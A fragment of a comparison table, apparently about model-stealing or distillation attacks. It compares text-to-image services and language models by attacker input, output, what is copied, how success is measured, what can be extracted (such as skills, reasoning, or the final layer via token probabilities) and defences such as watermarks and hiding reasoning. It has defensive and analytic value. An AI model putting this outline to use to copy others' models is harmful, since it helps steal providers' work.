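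| Text-to-image service | The prompt, but usually not the noise | One of many possible pictures | Style, prompt-following or a special skill | Benchmarks, style and quality scores | Style and skills | Watermarks that survive training; protective noise, if the attacker doesn't clean the pictures |
| Language model | The prompt | Text, perhaps token probabilities | The distribution of answers, or only a skill | Benchmarks; for the final layer, error in the weights | Skills and reasoning; with probabilities, the width and final layer | Restricting probabilities, hiding reasoning, comparing accounts |
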